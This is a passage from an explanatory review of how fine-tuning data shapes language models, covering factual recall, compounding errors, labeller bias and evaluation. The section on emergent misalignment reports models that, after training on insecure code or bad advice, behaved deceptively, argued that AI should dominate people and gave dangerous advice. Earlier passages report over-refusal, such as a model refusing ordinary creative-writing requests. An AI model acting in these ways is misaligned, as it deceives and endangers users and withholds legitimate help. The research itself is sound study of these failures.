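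Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to full-length answers from Open Assistant. They took 3,468 English first prompts with their replies, and had a model split each reply into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two of the five questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. By this standard, the base model knew 79.4 per cent of the factual claims, so roughly one in five went beyond what it could reliably recall.

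The researchers then had a model remove the unknown claims from the replies, or replace a reply with a refusal if too little remained. They trained one model on the original replies and another on the rewritten ones, and asked each for 500 short biographies. The share of claims that a fact-checking program could support rose from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 because the second model refused 252 of the 500 requests. Almost all the refusals in their two factual tests were on subjects the first model had made false claims about. The second model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, which it had no reason to refuse.

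A more controlled comparison varied only the share of known facts in the answers. Every training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of the factual claims kept | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first often refused to write a biography. The refusals probably helped only when the other answers stuck to facts the model had already learned. If the training data also includes confident answers about facts the model hadn't learned, the examples give no consistent rule for when to refuse. This fits Schulman's account well. Raising the share of known facts from none to half made almost no difference, which suggests that removing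 only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, although the comparison involved one small model.

Becker and colleagues found that an apparently simpler method, training the base model on its own answers, didn't help because those answers contain the model's false beliefs and guesses. *PRISM* (2026) describes two other methods. One filters examples by how familiar they are to the model, and the other trains the model to reject answers that don't match its knowledge.

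Kaplan and colleagues changed the training method but not the answers. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. Then they trained it on all the facts, adding a penalty when its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points instead of 15. Another method updated only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The model then kept most of the old facts but learned just 1 per cent of the new ones.

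They also tested both methods on 15,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. With normal SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below its level before training. With the penalty, it ended 1.7 points below its peak, and a judging model did not rate the answers as worse. Ordinary demonstrations therefore do cause damage, but probably much less than the experiments with isolated facts suggest.

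### Leaving the demonstrated path

During SFT, a model predicts each token of an answer from the writer's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it predicts from its own. If it chooses an unusual token, it has to continue from text unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes further unusual choices more likely.

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, offers a way to estimate how bad this can get. Suppose an answer has T tokens, and the model has a probability ε of leaving the expert's path at each token while it is still on it. In the worst case, the model never returns, so leaving at the first token spoils T tokens, leaving at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled tokens is then at most

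ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a result of this form, in which the total extra error can grow with the square of the length. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the path at each token, the probability that it leaves at some point in a 500-token answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. If it never returned, about 107 of the 500 tokens would be off the path on average. If each departure lasted only 10 tokens, the average would be about 5.

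A model's ability to recover therefore matters more than how often it departs from the demonstrations. A self-driving car trained only on good driving may have no examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road. A language model is usually better prepared because its pretraining data contain text of widely varying quality, including clumsy sentences, digressions and corrections.

A model can also depart from the demonstration without making an error. If the writer answered "It is Canberra" and the model begins with "Australia's", the model has departed from the demonstration at the first token but can still give the right answer.

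The risk is greater when an early choice commits the model to something false. Once a model has written that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, it may naturally go on to explain why Istanbul became the capital. In his talk, Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of hallucination. He suggested including demonstrations of admitting an error or challenging a premise, but thought the model would still need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

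A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), gives a less pessimistic estimate of how errors grow with length when the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. Added up over an answer, this loss reflects the probability of the whole answer. Suppose that, after training, the model's probability of producing an answer from any given set exceeds the writer's by at most δ. The model's chance of giving a bad answer is then at most δ higher than the writer's, however long the answers are. Length matters only if it makes a small δ harder to achieve. This improves on the quadratic result, but a developer rarely knows δ, and the bound is relative to a writer who may also make mistakes.

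*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-policy distillation is a better method when the expert's feedback is noisy. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own text and learns from the expert's assessment of it. A project with human writers could do something similar by having them correct the model's drafts. The dataset would then show how to continue from the kinds of text the model produces.

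### Wrong answers that change behaviour on other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave unsafe advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should dominate people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, varying the share of incorrect answers from 10 to 90 per cent. Some sets contained obvious errors and others subtle ones. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and used a model to judge whether the responses were harmful.

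| Incorrect share of training answers | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Code, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% harmful | 38.9% harmful | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained on a dataset that was 90 per cent obviously wrong financial answers recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil to put it out. It also advised someone repairing the roof of a three-storey building to wear ordinary sneakers.

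The results don't support the paper's warning of a dramatic loss of safety when just 10 per cent of the data is incorrect. At that level, the models gave no dangerous answers in finance, health or law, and 3 per cent of the coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o before the training. The answers did become less impressive. In finance, the judge rated 89 of the original model's answers excellent, but after training with 10 per cent obvious errors, it rated only 16 excellent and most of the rest good. The figures for how training on health data affected answers to unrelated questions are an exact copy of those for finance, so they provide no separate evidence.

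A smaller share of incorrect data may still be enough to change the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, tracked a pattern of internal activity called the "toxic persona", which became stronger with as little as 5 per cent incorrect data. Tracking this pattern could help developers detect suspicious data, but a stronger internal signal doesn't mean that users will see harmful answers.

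*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Amplifying a single pattern in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its responses misaligned. The paper traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns to represent such characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice strengthens its representation of a character who would give that advice, which also affects its answers on other subjects.

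The basic effect has held up in other models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models all became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice and on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Extra pretraining on text about well-behaved AI gave no meaningful protection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary chat data into training weakened the misalignment in some cases but did not eliminate it.

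The size and generality of the effect remain unclear. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, training on insecure code causes misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. This could help explain why Ouyang, T and Jin found no effect from code, although they used the same family of model as Betley and colleagues. The same paper excludes harmful answers about the training subject from its measure of broad misalignment. Otherwise, a model trained on risky financial advice would count as broadly misaligned for its answer to "How do I make a quick buck?"

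Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses it, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the usual tests use few questions, depend on the choice of judge and can misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment. A misalignment rate of zero on such a test is therefore reassuring but doesn't rule out rarer or different problems.

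### Harmful answers and ordinary mistakes

In most of these experiments, nearly all the training answers gave reckless advice on one subject, so a model could fit them by becoming reckless in general. Labellers' accidental mistakes are more scattered. No character trait or motive links the Dolly errors about Brazil's capital and border collies, for example, and most of the surrounding answers are correct.

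Ordinary mistakes at a rate of a few per cent are therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The finance results support this, since 3,000 wrong answers out of 6,000 had no measured effect on other subjects. But this is an inference, because the experiments used errors that researchers had selected or created, and nearly all started from models that already behaved well. An experiment that added real labeller mistakes to a base model's first demonstrations would be more relevant.

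Errors in human-written data are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. One contributor might give careless medical advice in hundreds of answers, or instructions that put helpfulness first might lead labellers to comply with many harmful requests. A model can learn such a pattern even if these answers are a small part of the dataset. Developers should check errors by writer and subject as well as overall, and remove consistently bad batches before dealing with isolated mistakes.

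### Choosing answers and deciding when to stop

Before training on an answer, a developer can check whether the base model recalls the facts in it, most simply by asking about each important fact several times in different words. Facts that the model sometimes recalls are worth keeping, since they were the most useful examples in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. If the model never recalls a fact, the developer can put the fact in the prompt, so that the model learns to use supplied text instead of its memory. The developer can also cut the claim or replace the answer with "I don't know."

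Developers should make these changes after the writers finish the original answers, which remain true whichever base model is used. The next base model will have learned different facts. "I don't know" is the right demonstration only for a model that lacks the fact, so a developer who changes base models needs to repeat the check.

When to stop training also depends on the data. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on known facts began to fall after one or two epochs, while in Gekhman and colleagues' it usually peaked after 5 to 10. InstructGPT's raters preferred models that had trained for longer. A developer can save the model at intervals and compare the quality of its answers and its accuracy on a few hundred facts that the base model knew. If the answers are still improving while accuracy falls, removing unknown facts from the training data or penalising changes in the model's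 probabilities may be better than stopping early.

Stopping training early can also limit emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so an earlier version could do the task and still behave well. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate versions, but cutting its learning rate to 3 per cent of the usual value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task.

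In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved behaviour on other subjects at the same or a lower training loss. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if a model can do a task well before its loss reaches its lowest point. In that case, the last part of training mostly makes the model copy the bad answers more exactly, and a developer loses little by leaving it out.

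## Checking whose views the answers carry

A dataset with no false or reckless answers can still favour one group's opinions. Asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a shopkeeper and a cyclist could write opposite answers without either making a factual mistake. Whether this makes the dataset biased depends on what "unbiased" means, and people use the word in at least four ways:

- **Representative:** the writers' opinions match those of a particular population.
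- **Neutral:** the answers take no side on disputed questions.
- **Equally good:** the trained model serves every group and language equally well.
- **Free of stereotypes:** the answers assume nothing about people because of the group they belong to.

These aims conflict. Suppose 70 per cent of residents of a Welsh city favour the ban on cars. In a representative set of ten answers, seven would argue for it and three against, so none would be neutral. Ten neutral answers would each give both sides, so nobody could tell from them what the residents think. If 5 per cent of residents prefer to use Welsh, a representative set of 1,000 answers would include 50 in Welsh, probably too few for the model to become as good in Welsh as in English. Some residents may also believe that women are bad drivers, and a faithful sample of local opinion would include that stereotype. Even a neutrality rule could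 let it in if a writer treated it as one side of a debate.

### Who wrote the answers

To judge whether a dataset's writers are representative, one has to know who they were. Kilcher and colleagues posted a survey on Open Assistant's Discord server and received 270 replies. The respondents' median age was 26, and 89.1 per cent identified as male. They varied much more in education and knowledge of AI.

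The respondents made up about 2 per cent of the project's more than 13,500 contributors. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points on the share of men, but the announcement mainly reached people who used Discord and were active at the time, as Kilcher and colleagues point out. Someone who wrote two messages after watching a Spanish video about the project may never have seen the announcement, and more replies from the same server wouldn't make up for missing such people.

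The survey also counted each contributor equally, regardless of how many of the answers used to train the model they wrote. Suppose seven of ten writers hold opinion A and three hold opinion B, but one of those three writes half of all the answers. If the other nine write equal amounts, 61 per cent of the answers will express B, the minority opinion. A few heavy users wrote much of the Open Assistant data, so even a perfect survey of its contributors could misrepresent the views in the data.

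About 40 labellers worked for OpenAI, and 19 of them answered its survey. Seventeen had a university degree, and 14 were under 35. The nationality percentages fit 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labellers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits these nationalities only if Bangladesh, usually considered part of South Asia, counts as Southeast Asian. Since the other 22 people's nationalities are unknown, a team of 40 could have included anywhere from 3 to 25 Americans.

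The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. This figure appears to refer to their judgements of model outputs, since agreement between two freely written answers would be hard to score. We can't tell from this average whether the labellers disagreed mildly on everything or deeply on some subjects. Ignoring ties, if a share p of labellers prefers the more popular of two outputs, two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every comparison were equally contentious, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that about 84 per cent of labellers preferred the more popular output each time. But the average would be about the same if the labellers were unanimous on 45 per cent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest.

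A writer's opinions matter most when a prompt asks for an opinion. Labellers marked 8.6 per cent of InstructGPT's demonstration training prompts as requesting opinionated content and 0.3 per cent as requesting a moral judgement. If those shares hold for the whole training set, about 1,100 demonstrations asked for opinions and about 40 for moral judgements. Opinions can also enter less openly, for example when a writer decides whether the surgeon in a story is a man.

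### What training does with disagreement

Suppose many writers answer the same question, and 70 per cent give answer A while 30 per cent give answer B. If each answer is one token and the model gives A the probability q, the average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 when the model gives both answers equal probability and 0.765 when it gives A 90 per cent. SFT therefore pushes the model to reproduce the writers' disagreement.

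What users see also depends on how the program picks tokens. Many programs first apply a temperature τ, as LIMA's builders did when sampling forum questions, by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A value below 1 favours the likelier answer:

| How the program picks | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| At random, temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
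| At random, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | 0% |

A model can thus learn the writers' opinions in exactly the right proportions and still express only the majority's. In longer answers, it can even express the minority's opinion instead. Suppose 70 per cent of answers support A and 30 per cent support B. The answers supporting A begin in three different ways, which account for 25, 25 and 20 per cent of all answers, while those supporting B all begin the same way. A program that always picks the most likely token will start with B's opening and will probably go on to argue for B.

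Most demonstration datasets contain one answer per prompt, so a reader can't tell whether writers would disagree about it or whether the answer reflects a minority view. The model can still learn how common each view is from many similar questions, so the disagreement can affect its behaviour even though nobody can find it by checking prompts one at a time.

### Stereotypes and political leanings

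OpenAI tested InstructGPT for stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs and with Winogender, which has 120 pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun. In one pair, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. Both tests score the entropy of the model's choice between the two sentences, from 0 when one sentence gets all the probability to 1 when the two are equally probable.

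| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, "respectful" | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, "respectful" | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

The last column shows the finished InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and further training on ordinary text. Without an instruction, it scored almost the same as GPT-3 on both tests, so the whole process brought no improvement. The SFT model tended to favor one option in a pair much more strongly than GPT-3 did. Its average score on Winogender is what a model would get by splitting its probability 89 to 11 on every pair, compared with 79 to 21 for GPT-3.

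OpenAI started RLHF from a different SFT model than the one in the table. That model was trained on the demonstrations for only 2 epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. The lighter SFT could explain part of the difference, so the table isn't enough to conclude that demonstrations introduced bias and the later training removed it.

The entropy score also doesn't show which sentence in a pair the model gave the higher probability. Entropy fell to 0.243 when OpenAI told the finished model to complete the CrowS-Pairs sentences in a respectful and unbiased way, and to 0.205 when OpenAI asked for the most biased and offensive completion. These opposite instructions had nearly the same effect, which suggests the score mostly reflects how certain a model is after any instruction. Ouyang and colleagues likewise say the pattern of bias is unclear.

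Evidence on Open Assistant's political leanings is even more limited. Kilcher and colleagues gave one of its models some of the political tests that an earlier researcher had given to ChatGPT, and found it "more balanced and varied". They call the results very preliminary. They also asked each question several times and kept the majority answer, which hides how divided the answers were, just as always taking the most likely token does. A model that supported a policy 60 per cent of the time would usually get the same result as one that always supported it.

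### Whose opinions trained models match

Opinion polls offer a more systematic comparison. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. For each question, they calculated

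1 − W/(N − 1)

and averaged the results. N is the number of answer options, and W is the least total movement along the scale of options needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. After tuning with human feedback, the groups that the models matched best shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. All the models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly.

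The scores for one base model, davinci, and one tuned model, text-davinci-003, show what the political shift consisted of:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched the views of every group, including liberals, less well than the base model did. It leaned left only in that its match with conservatives worsened more than its match with liberals. Its opinions had also become far more uniform. For example, it gave Joe Biden more than 99 per cent approval.

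The measure favours uncertain models. On a yes-or-no question where 70 per cent of people say yes, a model that always answers yes scores 0.7, while one that gives each answer equal probability scores 0.8. This may be why ada, one of OpenAI's smallest base models, scored higher than both models in the table for every political group. A model can therefore score highly because it has no clear opinions, rather than because it has learned the public's. Santurkar and colleagues also had to rely on incomplete public descriptions of the models, so their results don't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

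### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models released at several stages of training. One test used transcripts of a guessing game, in which one player described a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The researchers cut each transcript just before the right guess and asked the models to guess. The base model Mistral 7B was right only about 8 per cent of the time, whether the players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. The table shows how many percentage points two SFT models built on it gained:

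| Players | Mistral SFT | OpenChat |
|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 15.2 | 20.3 |

After SFT, the model was better for speakers of every dialect, but Americans gained most, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Later preference training changed much less. This is good evidence that the gap appeared during SFT, but not that the demonstrations caused it. A base model that can hardly play the game scores poorly on every dialect, so it can't show much of a gap. Mistral may have learned American English best in pretraining, with the gap becoming visible only once SFT taught it to follow the game's instructions.

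The results for languages point more clearly to the training data. In Tülu, an SFT collection that includes LIMA and Open Assistant, 13.1 per cent of the examples weren't in English, although its developers had meant to build an English model. The model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9 per cent English, became significantly worse at finding answers in six of the nine. Both models became worse at finding answers in Bengali passages. Tülu had only 71 Bengali examples among about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's data had none. The two models had different base models, so this isn't a controlled test, but small amounts of text in other languages probably helped.

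The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. All the models moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, China and Jordan, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. The shifts are modest. Meta never released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so the effect of SFT on that model can't be separated from the effect of RLHF.

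A reward model can have strong preferences that don't carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling project's reward model score every country as the answer. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated countries in a 2017 poll (a rank correlation of 0.93). But the Starling language model ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers suggest that preference training included few such questions, so the model kept what it had learned in pretraining.

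### When opinions change during training

The most direct comparison of SFT and preference training is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saved copies during training, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

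SFT changed the models' stances quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Models wrote the answers in both collections, so this is evidence about SFT and not about human writers. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's answers were so neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to refuse or avoid taking sides.

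They conclude that preference training rarely changes the stances a model learned in SFT. They think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data usually express similar opinions, so the data does little to push the model toward different ones. When the researchers built preference data in which the two answers took different stances, training did change the model's stances.

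"Rarely" seems too strong, though, because in their results for ordinary preference data, support for immigration rose by 2 points with one training method, 11 with another and 18 with a third. The 18-point rise exceeds the 15-point effect of SFT on Alpaca. A developer should therefore check a model's opinions after each training stage, since balanced demonstrations don't guarantee that those opinions will stay balanced.

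### Recruiting more widely and asking more people

Recruiting a more varied group of writers is an obvious remedy. This works well for languages, because only people who know a language can write good answers in it. It works less well for opinions, because a small team may include nobody from some groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random team of 40 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of its members. For a group of 1 per cent, the chance is 67 per cent. Capping how much any one person writes would also help, since a few heavy contributors can otherwise outweigh the rest of a carefully recruited team.

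Even a perfectly representative team of labellers follows someone's instructions when writing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of OpenAI's researchers as well as those of its labellers. The customers who supplied prompts weren't typical either. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

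Collecting several answers to the same prompt shows where writers disagree. If writers are divided 70 to 30, two writers chosen at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time. The chance of getting both answers is 63 per cent with three writers and 83 per cent with five. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most of its comparisons. But a project doesn't need extra answers to every prompt. Collecting two more for each of the 8.6 per cent of prompts that ask for opinions would add only 17 per cent to the total number of answers.

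Once the split among the writers' answers is visible, someone still has to decide how to handle it. Training on all the answers weights each view by its share among the writers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority, its members' preferences might deserve more weight, which would deliberately make the data less representative.

### Requiring several viewpoints

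Open Assistant handles disagreement within each answer, through a rule that replies should present at least two common viewpoints. Users then see more than one view whichever tokens the model samples, which avoids the problem in the 70/30 example. The rule is also easy to apply, because a single writer can follow it and a reviewer can check it.

Even under a rule to include common viewpoints, the writer chooses which ones to include, how well to argue for each, and whether the question is in dispute at all. A writer following the rule might leave out a small religious group's view of a law that mainly affects its own members. The writer might also present two sides when the evidence supports only one. OpenAI told labellers to reward humility about uncertain answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a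 cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. A rule about viewpoints therefore needs examples of questions it doesn't apply to.

### Publishing who the writers were

Publishing information about writers helps later users know where to look for problems, though it doesn't change the answers. According to Ryan and colleagues, OpenAI reported its labellers' demographics for InstructGPT, but the creators of most human-written preference datasets since then have not. A useful report would give the response rate and the amount of text from each group, as well as the number of people.

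Privacy limits how much detail a dataset can give about its writers. Seven of the ten nationalities in OpenAI's survey had only one respondent. If OpenAI had labeled each demonstration with its writer's nationality, a colleague could easily have identified everything written by the team's one known Zimbabwean. Broad categories protect small groups better but reveal less about their views.

### Representing a population or following a declared standard

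These remedies leave open whether a dataset should represent anyone's opinions at all. A developer could instead publish a standard for the answers. It might require writers to give the evidence on factual questions, describe the main positions on moral ones, and never infer a person's abilities from their sex or nationality.

There is a good case for writing answers to a declared standard instead of trying to represent a population's views. A representative dataset would reproduce the population's prejudices, and Santurkar and colleagues give matching racist views as an example of agreement that nobody should want. They also point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Developers would still have to decide which population to represent, since a model built for Americans may have users in Nigeria. A small team can apply a declared standard, outsiders can check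 individual answers against it, and people who dislike it at least know what they are objecting to.

One objection to relying on a standard is that whoever writes it may treat their own opinions as neutral, and the standard can make a narrow group's choices look like impartial rules. Writers must also interpret it, and people from different backgrounds may disagree about which questions are disputed or what counts as a stereotype. OpenAI's labellers had detailed instructions and could consult researchers, yet they disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

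Another possibility Ouyang and colleagues suggest is building models that different groups can adapt to their own values. That would avoid forcing one compromise on everyone, but such models could still affect people outside those groups, and someone would have to decide which groups get one.

On balance, a declared standard is the better aim for a general-purpose dataset, because a developer can check whether the answers meet it. Testing the standard still requires varied writers. A developer could give the same hundred contested prompts to people from several countries and political groups, ask them all to follow the standard, and compare their answers. If the answers differ systematically by group, the standard is too vague on those subjects. If the answers agree but readers from one group consistently find them unfair, the standard itself is more likely to be at fault.

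## Testing the trained model

A model still needs testing even if its developer carefully checked the answers it was trained on. Preference comparisons, like those behind LIMA's best-known results, measure fairly well whether an answer addresses the request and reads pleasantly, but a rater who can't check the facts has to judge it largely by how it sounds.

### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building such models. They collected about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output from the web and used them to fine-tune three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They varied the amount of training data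 from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitating models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. LIMA's 43 per cent against GPT-4 also includes ties.

Results were very different on three tests with fixed answers: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer) and HumanEval (programming problems). Training on the broad collection did not raise any score above the base model's, and adding more of that data sometimes lowered scores. Using a larger base model did raise them. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

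| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

These scores depend on answer format as well as knowledge. The prompts contained no worked examples, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. A model that had learned to reply in paragraphs could therefore lose marks for a correct answer, while one trained on short answers could gain marks without learning any new facts. But in their main tests on Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format, and training on the broad collection still brought no improvement. There is therefore good evidence that imitation added no general factual ability, but weaker evidence that it reduced that ability.

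The models did learn ChatGPT's style. The last column below compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers, as a rough upper limit.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
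| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT structured its answer much as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of four differences and a summary. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate.

A model wrote all the training answers in this study, so the study doesn't show that human-written demonstrations teach only style. But the raters would have had the same difficulty judging any fluent model. The researchers left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't help, since its ratings followed the same trends as the workers'.

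### Length, formatting and confidence

Asking raters directly about accuracy is only a partial remedy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that preference scores reflect many kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factual ones. It also found that an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought it contained. Demonstrations written in a confident style could therefore make a model trained on them seem more accurate than it is.

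Judges also tend to prefer longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken conversations, measured this bias at 17.3 per cent in model judges and 12.9 per cent in people. Some of the preference may be justified, because a longer response can contain more useful information.

Formatting is easier to isolate because a researcher can change it without changing the words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports tests in which judges saw the same content with and without markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five model judges chose the markdown version 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 per cent of the time, and two human annotators averaged 57 per cent. With so few pairs, the human figure is compatible with no preference, but most of the models clearly preferred markdown.

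Most of these judges would probably favour a model trained on neatly formatted demonstrations, even if its answers were no more useful. A developer can check for this by removing the formatting from both models' answers and comparing answers of similar length. If the preference disappears, the dataset has mainly taught presentation. Better presentation may still be worth paying for, but the judges' preference shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires checking the claims against sources.

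### Training settings that change the winner

Even with a perfect judge, the result of comparing two datasets can depend on how the researchers trained the models. Moon, Seo and Lim showed this in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) by revisiting a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which Llama 2 7B did better when trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers than on LIMA's examples.

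Moon and colleagues trained the same base model on each dataset under 16 settings, which combined two learning rates, two batch sizes, two schedules for lowering the learning rate, and either 3 or 15 epochs. GPT-4o then compared the models on three sets of prompts. At least five settings favoured the Alpaca answers and at least two favoured LIMA's. With batches of 256 and three epochs, the Alpaca answers won at the lower learning rate, but LIMA's won at twice that rate.

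The settings also made a large difference when the data stayed the same. Each row of the table uses 180 prompts to compare two models trained on the same examples. The alternative setting differs for each base model.

| Base model | Training data | Baseline setting better | Tie | Alternative setting better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | LIMA | 146 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Longest Alpaca answers | 145 | 9 | 26 |
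| Mistral 7B | LIMA | 81 | 7 | 92 |
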